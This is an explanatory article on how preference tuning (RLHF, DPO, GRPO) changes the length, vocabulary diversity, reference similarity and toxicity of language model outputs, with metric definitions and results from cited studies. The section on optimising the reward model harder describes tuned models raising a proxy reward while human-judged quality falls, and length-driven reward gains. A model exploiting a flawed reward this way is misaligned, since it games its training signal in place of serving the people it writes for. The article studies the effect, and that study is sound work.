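# Side effects of preference tuning on the length, vocabulary, quality and toxicity of language model outputs

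## How preference tuning works and how its side effects are measured

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect judgements about which of two or more answers to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. It normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text of every kind, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, name OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the systems trained with it.

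A preference judgement records which of two answers is better, but not why. Training on many thousands of these judgements therefore moves the model towards every property that tends to be more common in preferred answers, whether or not anybody intended it. Answers may become longer, overuse a few words, or read less like human writing. They may also become less abusive, though this is a side effect only in a loose sense, since developers often want it. Detecting any of these changes requires a measure and a baseline, and the choice of either can determine the result.

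### From pretrained model to reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. In pretraining, developers set these probabilities by running the model over a very large body of text and adjusting its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the text and that of the model. The divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. Here the samples come from the corpus, so the loss is large wherever the model gives a low probability to something that people did write.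 The pretrained model is therefore broad. It can continue a recipe, a sermon or a string of insults, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but trains the model on prompts paired with good answers written by people or a stronger model. Chaudhari and colleagues call this the behaviourist approach, because it copies good answers without any account of what makes them good. If the examples answer the same prompt in five different ways, an ideal SFT model reproduces all five in proportion to how often each appears. If the examples all come from one source with a consistent style, the model adopts that style.

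The next step turns comparisons into a score. In the procedure that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt x and a labeller picks one. The usual assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, is that some hidden reward r(x,y) governs the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

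The right-hand side depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a copy of the language model, replace its output with a layer that returns a single number, and fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result of the formula, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The score also doesn't record why labellers preferred an answer. If they pick the longer answer more often than its content warrants, the function that best fits their choices will give longer answers higher rewards, which is one source of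 what researchers call length bias.

### Reward against a KL penalty

In the last stage of classical RLHF the model trains against the reward model. It samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of answers that scored above expectation and lowers that of the rest, with a limit on how far one update can go. The quantity to maximise is

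E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which π started, and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. In practice developers subtract β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each sampled answer. The reward model also has a use without any further training: in best-of-N sampling one draws N answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score.

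The objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix one prompt and write the objective as a sum over all possible answers. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero. This gives r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0, and after rearranging and taking exponentials,

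π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

So the ideal tuned model is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The coefficient β fixes how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the reward of B is higher by 1. With β = 1 the optimum gives B about 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 the share is 65%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.98%. Yet a reward gap of 1 is, on the Bradley-Terry formula, one at which 27% of labellers would still have chosen A. A small β turns a moderate majority among labellers into near-unanimity in the output. (The number means something only relative to the scale of the rewards, so the β = 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues use is not comparable with a 0.05 on some other reward model.)

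Researchers disagree about how far the KL penalty protects variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among several if they tie, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They credit the KL term with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model, and Rafailov and colleagues likewise say that it prevents mode collapse, the shrinking of a model's output to a few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue, however, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at low regularisation strength the target distribution is itself concentrated, so training that works exactly as intended still yields a narrow model. The two-answer example supports this. They also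 mention the case of equal rewards, where the formula implies that two equally good answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so a good answer that was rare stays rare.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with pass-or-fail rewards, the network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. When β is small, the nearest policy it can represent may have few valid outputs and almost none of the original variety. This is a qualitative prediction, not a measurement. By contrast, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) has a theorem in which the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because with a penalty the optimum still gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce,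 and how evenly it does so depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward. The penalty limits the total distance from the reference model but does not control whether the change is in length, vocabulary or tone.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, seeks the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so estimating it takes a lot of computation, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The result is a classification loss on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and gives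 the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The coefficient β has the same role as before, but the KL constraint is now only implicit, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and enters through the reference model.

Recent recipes combine these pieces in other ways. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, study Olmo 3, an open family of models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards for results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The last stage had no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum does not describe it, and the limited length of the run is presumably what keeps the model near its starting point. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that omitting the penalty could help diversity. A penalty ties the model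 to a reference that earlier stages may already have narrowed. Without one, the model can return to kinds of answer that SFT and DPO had suppressed, provided these earn a reward. They list removing the penalty among the changes that appear necessary to change the final level of diversity.

### Length and vocabulary

The simplest measure of length is the number of tokens in an answer, which researchers usually report as a mean over a set of prompts. The same paragraph can have noticeably different counts under two models' tokenizers, so comparisons need a single tokenizer or a word count. A mean can also hide a few answers that ran to the generation limit.

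Lexical diversity is harder to measure. The oldest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Distinct-n generalises it to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, by dividing the number of distinct n-grams in a text or set of texts by the total number. Both measures fall as texts get longer, regardless of the writer's vocabulary, because each additional word or n-gram increases the total but increases the distinct count only if it has not occurred before. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace this criticism to psycholinguists of the 1940s, who saw the type-token ratio decline as a child said more.

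Liu and colleagues propose to divide by the number of distinct words one would expect at that length. Imagine drawing C words at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words. A given word fails to appear with probability ((V−1)/V)^C, so the expected number of distinct words is V(1 − ((V−1)/V)^C). The expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is the observed number over this expected one:

EAD = N / [V(1 − ((V−1)/V)^C)]

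where N is the number of distinct words. A toy vocabulary of 50 words shows the effect.

| Total words | Distinct words | Type-token ratio | Expected distinct words | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 16.6 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.625 | 27.7 | 0.90 |

The longer text looks clearly poorer in vocabulary when measured by type-token ratio, but the two texts have equal EAD scores, so the difference in ratio is due entirely to length. Since preference tuning often changes length, comparing type-token ratios before and after it risks mistaking a change in length for a change in vocabulary.

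EAD does not fully remove the length bias. It assumes that all words are equally likely, but in real text a few common words recur constantly, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell with length on data from Twitter. The size of the correction also depends on how much text is scored. With their recommended vocabulary of 30,522, a single text of 800 tokens has an expected count of about 790, so EAD and the plain ratio hardly differ. In a pool of several hundred thousand tokens, the expected count is almost equal to the vocabulary size V. The denominator then barely changes, so additional text can only hold the score level or raise it, and the bias against long answers becomes a bias in their favour. Liu and colleagues also compared both metrics with human ratings of ten dialogue systems, which is a small sample. EAD agreed better with the ratings than the original metric did, with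 rank correlations of 0.62 against 0.42 on one dataset and 0.65 against 0.62 on the other.

Linguists also use measures of lexical diversity that vary far less with text length than the plain type-token ratio. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the average ratio over a fixed-size window that slides along the text. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), which *Add-One-In* (2025) uses alongside the plain ratio, is the number of words divided by the number of "factors", stretches of text over which the running ratio falls to a set threshold. Both measures capture only local repetition, so they don't detect a phrase that recurs once a page.

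### Similarity to a reference answer

Many datasets supply a reference answer for each prompt, and some metrics score an output by how closely it matches that reference. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, measures the overlap between the two texts. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. ROUGE originally measured recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but many papers now report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. BLEU, developed for machine translation, is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams (sequences of n words) that also occur in the reference. It multiplies the geometric mean of the precisions for n from 1 to 4 by a brevity penalty, min(1, exp(1 − R/L)), where R is the reference length and L is the output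 length.

Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "the flight was cancelled because of fog", the output "fog grounded the plane" means much the same but shares only two words with it, for a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.36. It shares no pair of adjacent words, so its BLEU score without smoothing is zero. The output "the flight was not cancelled because of fog" means the opposite but has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.93. Longer answers tend to contain more of the reference and more that is not in it, which raises recall and lowers precision.

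BERTScore and SemScore compare embeddings instead of words. Embeddings are vectors that a neural network computes so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. BERTScore embeds every token in its context, matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other by cosine similarity, and averages the matches into precision, recall and F1. SemScore embeds the output and the reference each as a whole and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Both metrics give credit for paraphrases, such as the grounded plane example. They handle negation poorly, since a sentence and its denial share a topic and often have similar embeddings, and SemScore's single vector loses detail as the answer gets longer. A more basic limitation of all four metrics is that they treat one acceptable answer as the standard. This favors an SFT model trained on answers from the same source as the references,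 for reasons that have little to do with quality.

### Variety among answers

The same tools can measure the diversity of a model's own outputs. Self-BLEU computes a BLEU score for each text in a set, using all the others as references, and averages the scores. A high self-BLEU means low diversity. Like BLEU, it does not recognize paraphrases. It also depends on the number of texts in the set, and Liu and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows with the square of that number.

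Embedding-based diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. For K outputs with embeddings e₁ to e_K,

D = 1 − [2/(K(K−1))] · Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over pairs i < j

Researchers often compute the embeddings with Sentence-BERT, a network for comparing sentences. Values near 0 mean that all outputs have much the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues add the Vendi Score, which converts the same matrix of similarities into an effective number of different outputs, from 1 when all K are identical to K when none resembles another. They acknowledge that agreement between the two scores is not independent confirmation, because both use the same inputs. Like Kirk and colleagues, they also use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another; a set with more contradictions counts as more diverse.

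Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, question all such neural measures of diversity because the encoders learned from human writing, and nobody has shown that they stay reliable on incoherent text from weak models or the mannered prose of strong ones. The measures also don't account for quality, so random tokens would count as maximally diverse. Shypula and colleagues therefore count only distinct outputs that pass a quality test, a measure they call effective semantic diversity.

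Any diversity metric requires a choice of which texts to compare. Kirk and colleagues draw 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they compute the metric on the 16 answers to each prompt and average the results over the prompts. For cross-prompt diversity, they compute it once, on a set containing the first answer to each of the 500 prompts. A model can score low on one measure and high on the other. If it always gives the same tailored answer to a given prompt, it has no per-prompt diversity but may have plenty across prompts. Another model may vary its content from draw to draw but use the same template for every reply, which reduces its cross-prompt diversity. Per-prompt figures depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before each draw. Kirk and colleagues sample at 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so their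 absolute values are not comparable. Cross-prompt figures depend on the prompts, since 500 requests on 500 subjects guarantee some variety from any model that answers them.

### Toxicity and win rates

Researchers measure toxicity with a classifier that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find an output rude or abusive. The usual choice has long been Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Such classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, and they rely on vocabulary, so polite contempt can score low, while a quotation, text in a dialect or the mere mention of a minority group can score high.

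A mean score over many outputs is barely affected by rare bad cases, so researchers commonly report expected maximum toxicity. They sample several continuations of each prompt, typically 25, take the highest toxicity score among them, and average these maxima over the prompts. The result rises with the number of samples, so that number must be the same for every model. It also depends on how varied the continuations are. If 4% of a model's continuations are toxic, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%. For a model that is toxic equally often but repeats a single continuation for each prompt, only 4% of prompts will produce a toxic sample. A loss of variety can therefore lower expected maximum toxicity even when average toxicity is unchanged.

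Finally, quality is usually measured by a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's, often with ties counted as half a win. The judge may be a person or a language model. Kirk and colleagues show GPT-4 the prompt, a reference answer and the model's answer, and ask which answer is better. A win rate depends on the opponent, so 60% against a weak reference may indicate a worse model than 45% against a strong one. Judges also disagree with one another. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. Both human and model judges can favour long answers, and some benchmarks now correct for this bias. If the judge shares the preferences of the labellers whose choices trained the reward model, a higher win rate may show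 only that the model learned to please them.

### The choice of baseline

Whether diversity fell depends on the baseline. In an invented example, embedding-based diversity is 0.40 for a pretrained model, 0.20 for the SFT model made from it, 0.18 after preference tuning, and 0.15 for texts by people on the same prompts. The preference-tuned model's diversity is 55% lower than the pretrained model's and 10% lower than the SFT model's, but higher than that of the human texts.

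Comparing a preference-tuned model with its pretrained version shows the effect of post-training as a whole. Karouzos and colleagues use this baseline as they follow Olmo 3 from stage to stage. But a pretrained model often fails to answer the prompt, and some of the variety in its outputs comes from the different ways it fails. Comparing with the SFT model isolates the effect of the preference step, which is why Kirk and colleagues use that baseline. Comparing with human text shows whether the final model's output is unusual among things people write. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) makes this comparison with 120 model-written texts and 240 human-written ones. It treats the number of words, the number of distinct words and MATTR as separate measures, so that a difference in length stays visible. A human baseline for per-prompt diversity requires many people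 to have answered the same prompt, and few datasets offer that.

Even an SFT baseline may already contain some effects of preference tuning. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues use an SFT model trained on the outputs of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself been through RLHF. Comparisons between published models can also mix differences in method with differences in data. Shypula and colleagues sort models by training method in a table, but in its Llama 2 rows the SFT and DPO models come from the Tulu project and the PPO models from Meta, which used different data. Separating the two effects requires checkpoints from successive stages of a single training run.

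## Similarity to reference texts in summarisation and instruction following

People rated summaries higher after preference tuning, but the summaries' similarity to the reference texts stayed flat or fell slightly. In the standard example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

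Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The OpenAI team started with about 3 million such posts and kept those that came from forums a general reader could follow and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The posters' own summaries served as references, and the SFT models learned to imitate them. Labellers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries. The team fitted reward models to these choices and tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters with PPO and a KL penalty.

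Labellers preferred the summaries of the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. For the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was roughly 70%. Labellers gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark for overall quality on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from the SFT model of the same size. The largest improvement was in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary contains.

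Longer summaries can cover more of the source text, and the tuned models had learned to write longer summaries within the limit. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the labeller's choice from the models that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the preference at equal length. This adjustment lowered the rate at which labellers preferred the tuned models' summaries to the references by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of the gap between the tuned and SFT models at that size. The regression assumes that extra length helps every model equally, but a separate plot of quality against length also showed the tuned model scoring higher than the SFT model at every length plotted.

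Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to compare their preference-tuned model with an SFT model trained on better references. Labellers spent thousands of hours judging summaries, and the same hours spent writing references might have produced a stronger SFT model. The result therefore shows that preference tuning beat imitation of summaries written by Reddit users, which is easier to beat than imitation of careful professional summaries.

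ROUGE scores did not reflect the improvement. At a sampling temperature of 0, which the human evaluations also used, the tuned models scored slightly lower than the SFT models on the Reddit posts. At higher temperatures they scored higher, presumably because noisy sampling degrades their output less, as their distributions are narrower. Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether the better of two summaries from the same model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, got the higher ROUGE score. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with a labeller.

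| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | Longer summary wins | Higher ROUGE wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model | 68.6 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| 6.7B SFT model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| 6.7B tuned model | 60.4 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 49.9 |

For the tuned model, choosing the summary with the higher ROUGE score was no better than chance. Some of the drop reflects harder comparisons, since labellers also agreed less with one another (though the agreement figure has a standard error of almost 6 points). But picking the longer summary worked about as well as before, so harder comparisons cannot explain all of it.

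### Optimising the reward model harder

A high reward does not guarantee quality either. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward model to train models with different KL penalties, then had labellers compare their summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell as the predicted preference rose. One over-optimised model reached a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models.

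Optimising ROUGE directly had the same problem. The team drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than under best-of-N selection with the reward models. Both ROUGE and the reward models are proxies for quality that become unreliable when optimised too far, but the reward models were the better proxy on this task.

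When people edited summaries to improve them, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher in 89% of cases where the edit added length, the same rate as human judges. Where the edit shortened the summary, the reward model's rate was 66%, compared with 76% for the judges. Some of the tuned models' extra length may therefore come from the reward model rather than readers' preferences.

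### Why better summaries can match their references less

SFT trains the model to give the reference text a higher probability. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless change of synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate bad references as well as good ones. The preference-tuning objective has no term for matching a reference, so references influence the tuned model less directly. Training starts from an SFT model that learned from them, and the KL penalty keeps the tuned model near that starting point. Labellers also saw references among the summaries they compared, but the reward model learned to favour a reference only where labellers had preferred it.

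ROUGE and win rate against the references must eventually diverge. A model that reproduced every reference word for word would have a perfect ROUGE score and tie every comparison with the references, giving it a win rate of 50%. A model with a higher win rate must differ from the references somewhere. The difference can be small, and most ways of differing from a reference make a summary worse.

In one of the paper's examples, a 20-year-old asks for advice about a first date at the beach. His own summary, which serves as the reference, says that he is "terrified" and asks what to bring and do. The tuned model's summary adds that the date is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle there, and it replaces "terrified" with "nervous and excited". All of these details come from the post, but none of them matches a word in the reference. Counting by hand on lower-cased words gives a ROUGE-L F1 of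 0.33 for the tuned model's summary and 0.43 for the SFT model's. ROUGE-2 is higher for the tuned model, at 0.17 against 0.14, but is based on only a handful of shared word pairs. Stiennon and colleagues picked the post because it is short, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about average scores.

### InstructGPT and the loss on translation

A French sentence has fewer good English translations than a Reddit post has good summaries, so a drop in similarity is more worrying there. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same three-stage procedure to general instructions. The result was InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the largest one to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Plain PPO had nonetheless lowered scores on several public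 benchmarks, a cost that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
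| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On translation, the PPO model scored 13 BLEU points lower than GPT-3, and the SFT model scored about 5 points lower. The gap between the PPO and SFT models does not exactly measure the effect of PPO, because the PPO runs started from a different SFT model, trained with 10% pretraining data mixed in and for 2 epochs rather than the 16 used for the SFT model in the table.

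Some of the decline may come from how the answers were worded. SQuAD and DROP score word overlap with a short reference answer, so if the reference is "25 to 44", the correct reply "people aged 25 to 44" gets an F1 of only 0.75. But the PPO model did worse even though worked examples in the prompt showed the expected format. It also scored below GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing and the evaluation only compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed endings. The model had therefore probably lost some ability. It is less certain how much worse its translations would have seemed to a bilingual reader, since Ouyang and colleagues scored them only by BLEU.

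Their remedy was to keep training on the original kind of data. The variant in the last column, which they call PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective from the previous section:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[log π(x)]

The second expectation is over text from the pretraining corpus, so the new term is the ordinary pretraining objective with a weight γ of 27.8. For every answer the model generated in PPO training, it also processed eight pretraining examples. Adding this term recovered about 10 of the 13 points lost on translation and all of the loss on SQuAD. Labellers' preferences hardly changed, but the extra computation doubled the training time.

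A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, 100 times the default, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model. SQuAD and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to the prompts used in PPO, which came from OpenAI's customers and were overwhelmingly in English. A model can stay close to its reference on requests for stories and advice while its handling of French changes. The pretraining term applies to kinds of text that those prompts do not cover.

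### Reference similarity in 2025

More recent experiments give references a larger role. In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to produce answers of a requested length. They took questions from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT, and added a sentence to each stating the length of the answer in the dataset. Three epochs of SFT cut the mean deviation from the requested length from 108% to 6.05%. Of three further methods, ORPO, a relative of DPO that also includes an imitation term, lowered the deviation to 3.12% and DPO lowered it to 4.64%, while PPO raised it to 7.16%.

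Schenke and Baumann found no relevant change in SemScore, though they report this only in words. Their model trained on Llama's own answers stayed as close to the reference answers as the original Llama, while the one trained on ChatGPT's answers moved closer to ChatGPT. Tuning for a property other than content therefore need not make a model's answers less similar to the references, and where similarity did rise, the training text was the obvious cause. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary preference tuning, because no person judged any answers and the only goal was length.

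In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether similarity to reference answers predicts which answers people prefer. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models, and had stronger and weaker language models write reference answers. Picking the answer with the higher BLEU score against five references agreed with users' choices 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and always picking the longer answer reached 65.1%.

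These figures are compatible with ROUGE's roughly chance-level performance on Reddit summaries, because the comparisons were different. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately paired summaries from a single model, so that differences between models could not help the metric. Chatbot Arena pairs answers from different models, one of which may be plainly worse. The references also differed in quality, because a strong language model wrote a full answer to each Arena prompt, whereas the Reddit references were whatever summaries the posters had written. BLEU can therefore separate good answers from bad ones in Arena even if ROUGE fails to rank two good Reddit summaries.

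Chang and colleagues next used BLEU itself as the reward. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They chose the 5,000 prompts, from a pool of 50,000, on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU. Slightly under half the references in the pool came from people and the rest from language models. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

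| Base model | Before | SFT | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Using BLEU as the reward came close to using the reward model on two of the three base models and fell 2.4 points short on the smallest. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 35.3 with random rewards, so the gain was not an artefact of the training procedure. BLEU also beat SFT on the same references for both Qwen models, though SFT was slightly ahead on Llama. SFT raises the probability of one exact text, while GRPO starts from the model's own answers and favours those that share more with the reference, so the model can keep its own phrasing where the reference has nothing better.

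The human evidence is thinner. Two annotators, both co-authors who had not seen the outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model answer in the remaining 47.5%. On pairs where neither called a tie, their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On an automatic test of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model beat the reward-model-trained one on two of three question sets and tied on the third.

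Even the BLEU reward had a side effect on wording. The BLEU-trained Qwen models opened 27% and 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", which opens under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a latent tendency in Qwen.

### When a reference is a fair standard

Similarity to a reference is less informative when the reference is poor. On CNN/DM, a standard summarisation test made of news articles, labellers working for Stiennon and colleagues gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7. They gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23, which was still higher than the references after a correction for length, at 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the opening sentences scored at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10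 it contained information that was not in the article. A model with a perfect ROUGE score on this collection would have learned both faults. Chang and colleagues also found that reference quality mattered on Chatbot Arena, where similarity to a single reference from a strong model gave over 72% agreement with users. A reference from a very small model gave 60.9%, which was worse than choosing the longer answer.

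The length of the references also matters. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, wrote references 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, agreement with users dropped to 69.5%. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different. Embeddings do not solve the problem of correctness. One of Schenke and Baumann's models gave the speed of a swallow as 80 to 100 miles per hour and later in the same answer as up to 25, and SemScore largely misses contradictions of this kind.

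Reference similarity is a fair measure when the references are better than most of the outputs, the lengths are comparable, and either few answers are acceptable or several references cover the range of acceptable answers. It works best for separating models that differ clearly in quality, or for detecting the loss of an existing skill such as translation. A comparison between an SFT model and its preference-tuned successor often meets none of these conditions. The SFT model learned from the references, while the successor tends to write longer or shorter answers and, on open-ended tasks, may write better than the people who supplied the references.

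## Response length under PPO on three preference datasets

The Reddit summaries had a short length limit, so preference tuning could not lengthen them much, but answers to open-ended questions have more room to grow. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to tune LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three preference datasets. On one of them, longer answers accounted for almost all of the increase in reward.

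The datasets differ in where their preferences come from. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes is treated as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies and no human judgements. A language model wrote the rejected replies after being told to be unhelpful, or something similar. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, ran PPO from a published SFT model with a KL coefficient of 0.04, and sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts.

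Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Sampling stopped at about 256 tokens, so almost every tuned answer on Stack must have reached the limit. Without it, the rise on Stack would probably have been larger than the measured 27%.

### The reward gain at equal length

All three reward models tended to score longer answers higher, so PPO could raise the reward by making answers longer. To measure how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the SFT and PPO answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the mean reward of the SFT answers from that of the PPO answers. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both models. This average is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total rise in mean reward gives the share of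 the rise that longer answers do not explain.

In an invented case with two buckets, each model writes 100 answers:

| Length in tokens | SFT answers | Mean reward | PPO answers | Mean reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 180–199 | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The overall mean reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. At equal length, the PPO answers score only 0.1 higher, so 14% of the gain is not due to length. The other 0.6 comes from 60 answers moving from the short bucket to the long one.

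These are the results for the real models, with shares computed before rounding:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with KL coefficient 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

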